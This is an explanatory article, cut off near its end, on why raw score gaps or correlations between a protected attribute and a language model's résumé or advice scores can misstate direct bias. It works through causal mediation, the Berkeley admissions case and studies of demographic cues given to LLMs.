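# Why a correlation between a protected attribute and a language model's scores can overstate direct bias

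## What does an audit measure when it looks for bias in a language model's scores?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. People increasingly use language models to judge other people. The model receives a résumé, an essay, a patient's notes or a loan application and returns a score, which can be a number or a choice. Many countries restrict decisions based on race, sex, age and similar characteristics, which lawyers call protected attributes. A bias audit is an attempt to find out whether a model's scores depend on one of these attributes.

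Auditors usually begin by comparing group averages. If men average 74 and women 70, the four-point gap can combine several influences. The model may respond to sex itself, but it may also respond to work experience, which may differ between the men and women in the sample. The sample may also have been collected in a way that favors one group. The amount by which the model marks women down for being women may therefore be smaller or larger than four points. Separating these influences requires concepts from the study of cause and effect.

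### One résumé, one score

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, set up a task similar to one an employer might run. They prompt the model to act as a strict grader of résumés and give it a job description and one résumé. The model must reply with a single score from 0 to 100, in a fixed format and with no explanation. The résumé has a header with a name, location and contact details, followed by skills, work history and education. It does not state the applicant's sex.

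The team generated 60,884 of these résumés for five occupations: nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction laborers. They drew the applicants' characteristics from American survey data, so the men and women in the résumés differ roughly as men and women in those jobs do. For instance, most of the construction laborers are men, and women make up a larger share of the nurses and teachers. A real employer's applicants have such differences too, though not necessarily the same ones.

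Suppose the model gives a score of 72 to an applicant for an accounting job, a 34-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree and nine years of work experience. An auditor can't find bias or rule it out from that score alone, and needs something to compare it with.

### The raw gap

The cheapest comparison uses everyone else in the pile. The auditor obtains each applicant's sex from a separate record, averages the men's scores, averages the women's scores and subtracts. Write X for sex, with x₀ for female and x₁ for male, and Y for the score. The raw gap is then

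Δ = E[Y | X = x₁] − E[Y | X = x₀]

where E[Y | X = x₁] means the average score among the applicants who are men. A positive gap favors men. The auditor holds nothing else fixed: not experience, not education, not age.

The correlation between sex and score is the raw gap, Δ, on another scale. It equals Δ × √(p(1 − p)) / s, where p is the share of men in the pile and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation has the same sign as the gap and is zero exactly when the gap is zero, so any doubt about what the gap means also applies to the correlation.

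New York City has put a version of this comparison into law. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the calculation. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, works out what share of each group lies above it, and divides each share by that of the highest-scoring group. The rule illustrates this with an employer who scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, and of 76 women, 44.7%, which gives the women an "impact ratio" of 0.82. The auditor repeats the exercise for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex. Nothing in the required arithmetic asks whether the men and women had similar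 qualifications. (Enforcement is a separate problem. A state audit in December 2025 found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).)

A gap between men's and women's average scores shows that a model marks women down for being women only if the male and female applicants were otherwise alike, and in most real applicant pools they are not. If they were alike and the model ignored sex, the two averages would be nearly equal. Chance differences mostly average out over thousands of applicants, so a gap of several points has a cause other than chance. American courts give such gaps weight, since a plaintiff who challenges a seemingly neutral hiring practice must first show a difference in outcomes. Yu and colleagues accept group comparisons as a useful early indicator of risk, but they object to stopping there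 because the comparison doesn't explain what produces the gap.

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) recount the best-known example, which comes from university admissions, in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied and 34% of the women. Men and women who applied to the same department had about the same admission rates, even though the overall difference looks like bias against women.

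Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, put the gap in this case at 14 percentage points and describe two imaginary universities that would both produce it. At one, the admissions office ignores sex, but men apply more often to the departments that admit more people. At the other, the office ignores the department and gives men a 14-point better chance of admission. A court would presumably treat these universities very differently, but an auditor who has only the admission rates for men and women cannot tell them apart, even with data from many more applications.

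### A causal graph with four nodes

The two universities differ in the route by which sex affects the outcome, and a causal graph shows such routes. Each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may influence the second. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a four-node template called the standard fairness model, which fits the résumé task well.

In a diagram of these variables, the protected attribute is on the left and the score is on the right, with an arrow from the attribute to the score. The mediator is below that arrow, with one arrow coming in from the attribute and another going out to the score. The confounder is above, with arrows to the mediator and the score. A dashed, double-headed line between the confounder and the attribute means that the two are correlated for some reason not shown in the diagram, without the attribute causing the confounder.

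A mediator is a variable that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the score, such as years of experience. If women in an occupation have spent more time than men out of paid work to raise children, sex has affected experience, and a model that gives higher scores for more experience will reflect that difference in its scores.

A confounder affects the score and is correlated with the attribute, but the attribute does not cause it. Age can be a confounder. Suppose the accounting firm advertised its vacancy through a club whose older members are mostly men. The men who apply will then tend to be older than the women and have longer careers to list. Their average score will be higher even if sex has no effect on career length and no direct effect on the model's scores. The spurious part of the raw gap is the share that comes from confounders or from how the sample was formed.

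An arrow in such a diagram is a weak assumption, because it allows for an influence that may be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the real assumptions are in the missing arrows. By drawing no arrow from sex to age, for example, the auditor assumes that sex does not affect age, which is fairly safe. It is harder to decide how to classify where someone lives. Plečko and Bareinboim mention zip code as an example of a confounder, while Yu and colleagues treat an applicant's state of residence as a mediator. Either can be reasonable, depending on whether the protected attribute influences where people live. The auditor has to decide this, because it can't be determined from the scores.

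### Total, direct and indirect effects

With the graph, the auditor can ask what would happen to the scores if sex changed and everything outside its influence stayed the same. Such a change is called an intervention. It sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and lets its effects follow. In the graph, this means erasing every link that leads into the variable. The average score among men is not the same quantity as the average score if every applicant had been a man. In the accounting firm's pile, the men are older than the women, so the first average describes an older group, whereas the second covers applicants of all the ages in the pile.

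No one can carry out this intervention on actual applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim say as much, and reply that the quantity still has a definite meaning once someone has specified a causal model. (What the intervention could mean for a program that sees only text is a further difficulty.)

A potential outcome is the score that an applicant would receive under such an intervention. The 34-year-old accountant has two. One is the 72 that the model gave her as a woman. The other is the score it would have given her had she been a man, with whatever changes to her résumé would have followed. For any applicant, the auditor sees only one of the two scores and has to infer the other.

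Suppose, using invented numbers, that experience is the only mediator we consider, and that if this applicant had been a man, the résumé would have had a man's name and eleven years of experience instead of nine. If the model would have given that résumé 79 instead of 72, the total effect of sex on her score is seven points.

We can split the seven points by scoring a third résumé with the man's name and the woman's nine years of experience. If it scores 74, changing only the name raised the score from 72 by two points, which is the direct effect. Adding the man's two extra years of experience then raises the score to 79, so the indirect effect is five points.

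The formal definitions do the same thing and then average over all applicants. Write Y(x) for the score when sex is set to x, and W(x) for the value that the mediators would take in that case. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is then the score of the hybrid, with sex set to male and the mediators left as they would have been for a woman. In the form that Yu and colleagues use:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]
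- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))]

The hybrid term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels in the sum and TE = NDE + NIE. "Natural" means that the mediators take whatever value they would have had for each person, rather than one value imposed on everybody. Plečko and Bareinboim write a minus sign in place of the plus because they measure the indirect effect in the opposite direction, but the content is the same.

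A direct effect means little without a list of its mediators. In the example, the only mediator listed was experience, so the model's response to the name counted as direct. Yu and colleagues list education, experience, name and state of residence, so they count a response to the name as indirect. If education were removed from their list, any effect of sex that runs through education would become part of the direct effect, even though the model and its scores had not changed.

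The direct effect is also an average, so it can be zero even when there is direct bias, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical company that favors men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. With equal numbers of younger and older applicants, the natural direct effect is exactly zero, even though the company takes sex into account in every decision.

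Auditors who write the résumés themselves can also remove arrows from the graph by design. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which researchers made about 361,000 fictitious résumés, assigned experience, education and skills at random, and chose names to signal sex and race. Five language models then scored the résumés from 0 to 100. Because of the random assignment, a gap in scores between groups of names cannot come from a systematic difference in qualifications, as it could with real applications.

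### The gap and the direct effect

American discrimination law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of their group, and disparate impact, which is using a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a disadvantage. An employer can sometimes justify disparate impact by the needs of the job. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe disparate treatment as a matter of procedure and disparate impact as a matter of outcome. The direct effect is the closest of the quantities above to disparate treatment, and "direct bias" usually means that a model has a nonzero direct effect.

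The Berkeley puzzle showed that a large raw gap can exist without a direct effect, but a direct effect can also exist without a raw gap. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine an automated system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalizes those whose classes started the year with low marks. It fires 5.8% of the teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones, so the raw gap is zero. But the neighborhood of the school is a confounder, because it affects both the level of the class and the chance of being fired. In rich neighborhoods the system fires a quarter of the teachers who have weak classes, but there are so few of them that this barely changes the overall rate for teachers with weak classes. The system would fire 13% of all teachers if they all had weak classes, and about 4.4% if they all had strong ones. There are no mediators in this example, so the whole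 difference of nearly nine points is a direct effect that a comparison of raw rates would not detect.

For the résumé grader, the question is how far, and in which direction, the raw gap E[Y | X = x₁] − E[Y | X = x₀] can differ from the natural direct effect E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)], given a set of applicants and a stated list of mediators.

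## Why does the raw gap differ from the direct effect?

If the scoring rule is simple enough, we can write the raw gap as the direct effect plus other terms and see how large each one is.

### The gap in a linear model

Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the applicant's sex, years of experience and one confounder. Let X be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, W the years of experience and Z the confounder. Then

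Y = a + αX + γW + δZ + noise

Between a man and a woman with the same experience and the same value of the confounder, the man scores α points more. Each year of experience is worth γ points, and each unit of the confounder is worth δ points. The noise stands for whatever else moves the score, and it averages zero in both groups. Experience gets an equation of its own:

W = b + βX + noise

Here β is the number of years that being a man adds to a career, or takes away if β is negative.

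To get the raw gap, average the score over the men, average it over the women and subtract. The constants cancel and the noise averages out, which leaves

Δ = α + γβ + δd

where d is the men's average value of the confounder minus the women's. The first term, α, is the direct effect. The second is the indirect effect, the years that sex adds times the points that each year earns. The third is the spurious part.

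*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) uses the same model without the confounder, so the gap is α + βγ. The same formula applies to the imaginary university in their earlier *Causal Fairness Analysis*. Male applicants there are 20 percentage points more likely than female applicants to choose a science department, and applying to one raises the chance of admission by 70 points. The university ignores sex, so α is zero and the gap is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points.

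The confounder often affects experience as well as the score, as age does. If each unit of the confounder adds κ years of experience, the gap becomes α + γβ + (δ + γκ)d, and the difference in experience observed in the files is β + κd. Only the β years belong to the indirect effect of sex, so an auditor who multiplies the whole difference by γ wrongly includes the κd years that came from age.

### A worked example

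In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to score applicants for nursing jobs. The model gives a man one point less than a woman with the same experience, so the direct effect is −1. Men in the area tend to enter nursing later in life, so the male applicants have on average two years less experience. The model adds 1.5 points for each year of experience, so this difference lowers the men's average score by three points.

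The auditor's file also combines two batches of applications, which the hospital scored with differently worded prompts. The more lenient wording gives every résumé five extra points. By an accident of record-keeping, the lenient batch holds 30% of the men and 70% of the women. This changes the gap by 5 × (0.3 − 0.7), or −2 points.

The raw gap is therefore −1 − 3 − 2 = −6. Someone who took it for direct bias would overestimate the bias sixfold.

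Now keep the model and the batches as they are, and change only how much experience the men have compared with the women.

| Men's experience compared with women's | Direct effect | Through experience | Through the batches | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years less | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 |
| 1 year more | −1 | +1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 1.6 years more | −1 | +2.4 | −2 | −0.6 |
| 2 years more | −1 | +3 | −2 | 0 |
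| 4 years more | −1 | +6 | −2 | +3 |

In every row, the model lowers a man's score by one point because he is a man. But the auditor would report a serious bias against men in the first row, no bias when the men have two more years, and a bias in their favor when they have four more.

If the sum of the indirect and spurious parts has the same sign as the direct effect, the raw gap overstates the direct effect. If the sum has the opposite sign and is smaller than the direct effect, the gap understates it. If the two are equal in size, the gap is zero, and if the sum is larger, the gap has the wrong sign. Once the sum is more than twice the direct effect, the gap is also too large, as in the last row. The indirect and spurious parts can also have opposite signs. When the men have one more year of experience, that raises their scores, but the batches lower their scores by more, and the gap still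 overstates the bias. If the direct effect is zero, any gap overstates it.

Two employers can use the same model and measure different raw gaps because their applicants differ. A raw gap of zero doesn't rule out direct bias, because effects in opposite directions can cancel, as they have in audits of real résumé scores.

Mistaking the raw gap for direct bias does more harm when someone acts on it. If the hospital responds to the six-point gap by adding six points to every man's score, the gap falls to zero, but a man now scores five points more than a woman with the same experience whose résumé went through the same prompt. The hospital has replaced a small direct bias against men with a larger one against women. Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general version of this for trained predictors: forcing the raw gap to zero during training is almost never enough to control the causal effects.

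### The general split

A language model has no particular reason to score by weighted sum. Fortunately, the split into three parts doesn't need one. Start with the raw gap, add and subtract the averages E[Y(x₁)] and E[Y(x₀)], which are what the whole pile would score if everyone were a man or everyone were a woman, and regroup:

Δ = NDE + NIE + SP

SP = (E[Y | x₁] − E[Y(x₁)]) − (E[Y | x₀] − E[Y(x₀)])

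NDE and NIE are the natural direct and indirect effects, and SP is the spurious part. The decomposition is Plečko and Bareinboim's, except for the sign of the indirect effect.

The hospital's numbers can illustrate the spurious part. Suppose the file has equal numbers of men and women, so half of all applicants are in the lenient batch. If everyone were a man, half would still be in it, because sex has no influence on the batch. Only 30% of the actual men are in it, so the first bracket is 5 × (0.3 − 0.5), or −1. Among the women, 70% are in it, so the second bracket is 5 × (0.7 − 0.5), or +1. Subtracting the second from the first gives −2, as before.

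The equation holds for any model because the added terms cancel. Estimating its three parts from data is much harder and requires assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data.

Plečko and Bareinboim also show why it is useful to split the raw gap into parts. If a decision does not respond directly to sex, the natural direct effect must be zero, so a nonzero value proves a direct response, which a nonzero raw gap does not.

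The raw gap can be split in more than one way. The natural direct effect averages over all applicants, but an auditor could average over only the women. The choice matters for the hypothetical company that favors men among younger applicants and women among older ones, because the two biases cancel in the average over all applicants. The women who apply there are younger on average than the men, and Plečko and Bareinboim calculate that they are 3.6 percentage points less likely to be hired than they would be as men. The other parts of the split must also be redefined for the women so that the total still equals the raw gap.

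All of this assumes that the applicants in the file are the population of interest. If they are a skewed sample of a larger pool, the selection itself can create a gap. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) imagine a hiring system that may be biased by candidates' political beliefs, and an auditor whose data come mainly from labor union records. In their example, liberals and people who get the job are both more likely to join a union.

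Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives apply, and the system hires half of each group. Every liberal joins the union, but conservatives join only if they get the job. The union's records contain 100 liberals, 50 of them with jobs, and 50 conservatives, all with jobs. The auditor finds a 50-point gap in favor of conservatives, even though the system ignores politics. Statisticians call union membership a collider because belief and hiring both affect it. A résumé audit runs the same risk if the employer kept only some of the files and which files it kept depended on both group and score.

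### When a year of experience is worth less to one group

In the hospital example, each year of experience added 1.5 points to an applicant's score, whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The attribute and the mediator would interact if the model weighted experience differently by sex. For example, without the batches, a woman's score might be 50 plus 1.5 points per year of experience and a man's 54 plus 1 point per year, with the women averaging ten years of experience and the men eight.

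The women then average 65 and the men 62, for a total effect of −3. How much of that is direct? There are two ways to find out:

- Give the men the women's ten years. They would average 64 against the women's 65, so the direct effect is −1 and the remaining −2 is indirect.
- Give the women the men's eight years. They would average 62, the same as the men, so the direct effect is 0 and all −3 points are indirect.

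Both calculations are correct. Cheng, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders*, define both direct and both indirect effects, and write the total effect as half the sum of all four. Here the total is half of −1 + 0 − 2 − 3, which is −3. The natural direct effect in the split above uses the women's experience, so it would be −1. An auditor who reports only the second calculation could conclude that the model has no direct bias, even though it takes two points from a man with twelve years of experience.

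Mixing the two calculations can also produce direct and indirect effects that don't add up to the total effect. Binkyte and colleagues define the indirect effect by keeping the attribute at its starting value and changing only the mediators, which gives −3 here. Their direct effect is −1. The sum is −4, a point more than the total effect, and the extra point comes from the interaction. Without an interaction, the two calculations give the same result.

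An interaction also means that a single average can describe some applicants badly. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a startup gives men a 10-point better chance of being hired, but only if they have fewer than 20 years of education. The average direct effect is 9.2 points, but the effect is zero among applicants with more than 20 years of education. The startup truthfully tells a court that it mostly cares about highly educated applicants and doesn't discriminate among them, but the 9.2-point average is also correct.

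### From a gap to a correlation

Reporting a correlation instead of a gap adds another distortion. Because r = Δ × √(p(1 − p)) / s, the correlation also depends on the share of men, p, and on the standard deviation of the scores, s. Take the hospital's gap of −6 and a standard deviation of 12. If half the applicants are men, the square root is 0.5 and r is −0.25. If a tenth are men, the square root is 0.3 and r is −0.15. The men are six points behind in both cases, but the correlation looks much weaker when there are few of them. (Changing the share of men also changes the standard deviation a little, but not enough to affect these figures at two decimals.)

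A smaller score gap can produce a larger correlation when the groups are closer in size. With the same standard deviation, a four-point gap between groups of equal size gives a correlation of about 0.17 in absolute value, while a six-point gap that affects a tenth of the applicants gives about 0.15. An auditor who ranks protected attributes by correlation will therefore tend to rank those of small minorities too low.

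The correlation also depends on the spread of the scores. If a hospital attracts both new graduates and nurses with thirty years' experience, its applicants' scores will vary widely. If the standard deviation were 24 instead of 12, the same six-point gap between groups of equal size would give a correlation of only −0.125. With more similar applicants and a standard deviation of 6, it would be −0.5.

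Plečko and Bareinboim show that the covariance (the correlation before rescaling) splits into a causal part and a spurious part. In the hospital's case, with groups of equal size, about −0.17 of the −0.25 correlation comes from the causal paths and −0.08 from the batches. The direct effect alone accounts for −0.04. A small correlation can therefore come from a mostly spurious gap, and it doesn't show that the direct effect is small, because parts with opposite signs can cancel.

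### Berkeley, 1973

The Berkeley admissions data contain a real reversal. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who worked at the university, examined 12,763 applications to 101 graduate departments and programs. If the 8,442 men and 4,321 women had shared the same overall chance of admission, 277 more women would have been admitted, a shortfall very unlikely to be due to chance.

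Because departments made the admissions decisions, Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for the campus-wide shortfall of women. Of the 85 departments where they could compare men and women, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. These results did not explain the large campus-wide shortfall.

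The gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English and 2% in mechanical engineering. To show how this creates a gap, Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, machismatics and social warfare. Machismatics admits half of its 400 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants. Social warfare admits a third of its 150 male applicants and a third of its 450 female applicants. Together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women, though neither department treats men and women differently.

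The linear formula gives the same answer. About 73% of the men apply to machismatics and 31% of the women, a difference of 42 points. The chance of admission is about 17 points higher for machismatics applicants. Multiplying the two differences gives a gap of seven points, all of it indirect.

Bickel and colleagues then used each department's own admission rate to recalculate how many women Berkeley should have admitted. They got about 1,433, while Berkeley had admitted 1,493. The shortfall of 277 women had become a surplus of 60, which would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. In the previous four years, the same calculation gave results between 4 too few and 25 too many, all within the range of chance. The reversal mattered because federal agencies looking only at the campus-wide figures might have felt justified in withholding research funds from the university.

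The surplus is small, at 1.4% of the women who applied. It is also a net figure, and Bickel and colleagues warn that strong biases in opposite directions could offset each other within it.

Many retellings use only the six largest departments, where the raw gap is about 14 points, the figure that Plečko and Bareinboim use. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, work from these admission rates:

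| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Freedman and colleagues recalculate the overall admission rates as if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions. They weight each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants and get 39% for men and 43% for women. The 14-point advantage for men becomes a 4-point advantage for women.

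The four-point figure depends on how we weight the departments, because the difference between men's and women's admission rates varies by department. If we weight them by where the women applied, as the natural direct effect does, the overall difference is almost exactly zero. If we weight them by where the men applied, women's admission rate is seven points higher. Most of that difference comes from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men but received only 108 applications from women, against 825 from men. The same table therefore supports a direct effect of zero, or of four or seven points in women's favor, and none of these is close to the raw gap.

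### What holding the department fixed leaves open

Comparing men and women within departments treats department choice as a mediator and removes its influence from the result. Whether to remove it is partly a question of values. Applicants choose their departments, but *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that outside influences such as gender norms and a lack of role models affect their choices. Bickel and colleagues traced the gap to earlier stages of education and wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects. A direct effect near zero suggests that the admissions committees weren't biased, but it doesn't show whether there was bias at those earlier stages.

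A second, statistical difficulty affects the direct effect itself. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women applying in any one field were equally qualified, and they said they could not easily test this. The data contain no measure of qualifications, and the machine learning book *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that women who applied to engineering in 1973 were better qualified than the men.

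Suppose an engineering department admits 80% of strong male applicants and 40% of average ones. Half the men who apply are strong, so it admits 60% of the men. Only strong women apply, perhaps because the others have been discouraged, and it admits 60% of them. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within the department would show no gap, even though a strong woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than a strong man's.

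The statistician William Kruskal raised the general form of this problem with Bickel. If something unmeasured affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission, holding the department fixed can give the wrong answer. This can happen even if the men and women in the whole applicant pool are equally able, because those in the same department may differ in ability. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) recounts the exchange and reanalyzes the case with causal models that allow for such a hidden common cause.

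## What is the protected attribute when the model sees only text?

A language model that scores a résumé receives words and nothing else. The employer may have the applicant's sex on file, but sex can affect the score only if something in the model's input differs because of it. A man and a woman who submit identical text will get the same score, apart from the random variation that would also appear if the model scored one résumé twice. (The input can include more than the résumé. The instructions, any earlier conversation and any stored notes about the user all count.)

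Because the model sees only text, the natural direct effect is zero for every model if the auditor treats the whole text as a mediator. Here T is the whole text and f(T) is the score the model gives it. The hybrid résumé in the definition has sex set to male but keeps the text it would have had for a woman, so its score is f(T(x₀)), the same as the woman's résumé. The natural direct effect is therefore E[f(T(x₀))] − E[f(T(x₀))] = 0, even for a model instructed to take ten points off any résumé with a woman's name. To get a meaningful direct effect, the auditor has to decide which words stand for the attribute and which are content.

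### Three things an auditor can mean

"Race" or "sex" in an audit can refer to any of these:

- The recorded attribute, which a separate file lists for the person, often because the person reported it on a form.
- The identity cue, which is the wording that signals a group to the model, such as a name, a pronoun, a label or a dialect.
- The inferred group, which is the answer the model gives when someone asks it to guess the person's race or sex from the text.

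An applicant's recorded race, the race her name signals, and the race the model infers may not match. If a Black woman is called Emily Walsh, her name does not signal her recorded race. The model may also fail to infer it, either guessing that she is white or making no guess.

The three methods also measure different things. Comparing recorded groups shows whether Black applicants get lower scores. Changing a cue shows whether a particular name or phrase lowers the score, whoever uses it. Sorting applicants by the race the model guesses shows whether its scores correlate with those guesses. A model can give Black applicants lower scores without guessing that any of them are Black, because it may respond to features of their writing that it doesn't connect with race.

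### Where the cue ends and the content begins

Whether a model's response to a name counts as direct depends on which attribute the study chooses. Yu and colleagues count it as indirect because the attribute in their causal graph is the applicant's sex, which influences the name that the parents choose. The fictitious résumés in the experiment that VoxDev describes have no real applicants, and so no recorded sex for the name to mediate. The attribute there is the name itself, so a response to it is direct. The same model, scoring the same résumé in the same way, could have a direct effect of zero in the first kind of study and of several points in the second.

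Longer texts can be divided in more ways. The accountant's score would have been seven points higher had she been a man. Her name accounts for two of those points, and her two missing years of experience account for the other five. Suppose her résumé explains the missing years with a line about maternity leave, and that the line itself accounts for one of those five points.

| Words that the auditor counts as the attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
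|---|---|---|
| None, so that the whole text is a mediator | 0 | 7 |
| The name | 2 | 5 |
| The name and the maternity-leave line | 3 | 4 |
| Everything that would have been different for a man | 7 | 0 |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, so the scores can't determine which row to use. An auditor might choose the third row because American law treats discrimination over pregnancy as sex discrimination, or the second because it matches the simplest edit test.

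Dialect is harder to separate from content than a name is. It can appear throughout a text, and in some tasks it overlaps with what the employer or teacher wants the model to judge. Grammar is part of the content when a model grades essays for command of standard English, but it is arguably only a cue to the protected attribute when the model grades the same essays for historical knowledge.

### Four ways to signal the same group

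Most audits use one kind of cue to represent a group. This would be harmless if all cues for a group changed a model's answers in the same way. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 14.8 million prompts.

The prompts are requests for advice. One user describes a symptom and asks whether to see a doctor, another describes a job offer and asks what salary to request, and a third describes treatment at work and asks whether it is illegal. The model must reply with yes, no or a dollar figure. Tonneau and colleagues chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's race or sex, so they could treat any difference in answers between groups as bias.

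They signaled that a user was Black in four ways:

- A stored note gives the user's first name, from one of three published lists of names.
- The request itself is in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. A language model translated the requests, and a native speaker checked every component.
- The prompt begins with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black user, from one of two datasets.
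- A stored note says so outright, for example that the user "is a Black male".

White users got matching names, conversations and notes. The dialect test used the original request in standard English, with no cue, as the comparison. The models tested were the small open models LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

For each request, the team subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one, which gave thousands of shifts for each cue. They then correlated the shifts from different cues. A correlation near 1 means that two cues raise the answers to the same requests and lower them for the same others.

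| What the team compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and outright statements | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and white versions of the same kind of cue | 0.98 |

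The three name lists have few names in common but produce almost identical shifts, so an audit that switched lists would probably look well replicated. Switching from names to dialect changes the pattern a great deal. In the last two rows, the kind of cue matters more than the group it signals. Replacing a Black user's name with a white user's name hardly changes the pattern of shifts, but replacing the name with another kind of cue for the same group changes it considerably.

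But a correlation of 0.98 does not show that the two groups get equal answers. If a model recommended $2,000 less to every Black user than to the matching white user, the shifts for the two groups would still correlate perfectly. The team also had to compare average answers to find out which group does better.

### When the direction reverses

Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for white users, separately for each cue, model and type of advice. A ratio above 1 means that Black users got more yeses or higher salaries. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 across cues. Depending on the cue, an auditor would conclude that the model is either less or more willing to tell Black users that someone has broken the law.

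In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three types of advice, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Gender also produced reversals in eight of the nine.

The team also found that in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, an auditor who used only one cue would disagree with the direction that most cues supported. For race, dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations and conversation history in five, while names rarely did. But the majority is a weak standard because it can be wrong about the model, and three of the votes come from name lists that behave almost identically, which makes names look more reliable than they may be.

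Most of the group differences are small. In salary advice, GPT-5.2's ratio stayed between 0.999 and 1.018, so the largest difference was less than $2,000. Yet in a smaller rerun of the experiment, its average recommendation ranged from about $81,700 to $93,600 depending on the kind of cue. The choice of cue can shift recommendations for every group by thousands of dollars, so it can easily reverse a small difference between groups.

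### Why the cues disagree

One possible explanation is that some cues signal the group more strongly than others. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | OLMo2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
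| Outright statement | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| Dialect | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Names, depending on the list | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | 0% | under 1% |

An audit based on names therefore tests a signal that these models usually don't report as a sign of a Black user. A finding of no bias could mean that the model treats Black and white users alike, or that the cue was too weak to register. (A model's answer to a direct question is only a rough guide to what happens when it gives advice, as the team acknowledges.)

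The other explanation is that cues also change the prompt's language in ways such as length and reading level, and the model may respond to these features rather than to race. An average request without a cue is 42 words long and reads at about a sixth-grade level. Adding an earlier conversation makes the prompt four to seven times as long and raises its reading level by about five grades. Dialect lowers the reading level by about two-thirds of a grade without changing the length.

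OLMo2 never inferred that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, but it recommended salaries about 8% lower to those users than to users of standard English. An audit of inferred race would therefore miss the worse advice given to Black users who write in the dialect.

To compare the two explanations, the team estimated how the answers varied with the signaled race, the model's guess of the user's race and the reading level, with the request held fixed. Reading level mattered in all nine combinations of model and advice, and the guess mattered in seven. In those seven, the guess had a larger estimated effect than the signaled race. GPT-5.2's salary figure was $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than white, but only $238 higher when the signaled race was Black.

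These estimates are less secure than the reversals because the model's guesses were not randomly assigned. A name that leads to a guess of "Black" may differ from other names in other ways. When the team also controlled for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, the guess had a clear effect in only four of the nine combinations, none with GPT-5.2. The measured features also explained little of the variation in the answers, which leaves much of what makes one cue differ from another unknown.

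### Declaring an identity and using a dialect

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares stating an identity with signaling it through language. Two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, were asked to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". In some prompts the user says he is a Black, white or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. In others the user states no identity, and the instruction is written in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English or standard English. Each sentence opening stays the same across these prompts.

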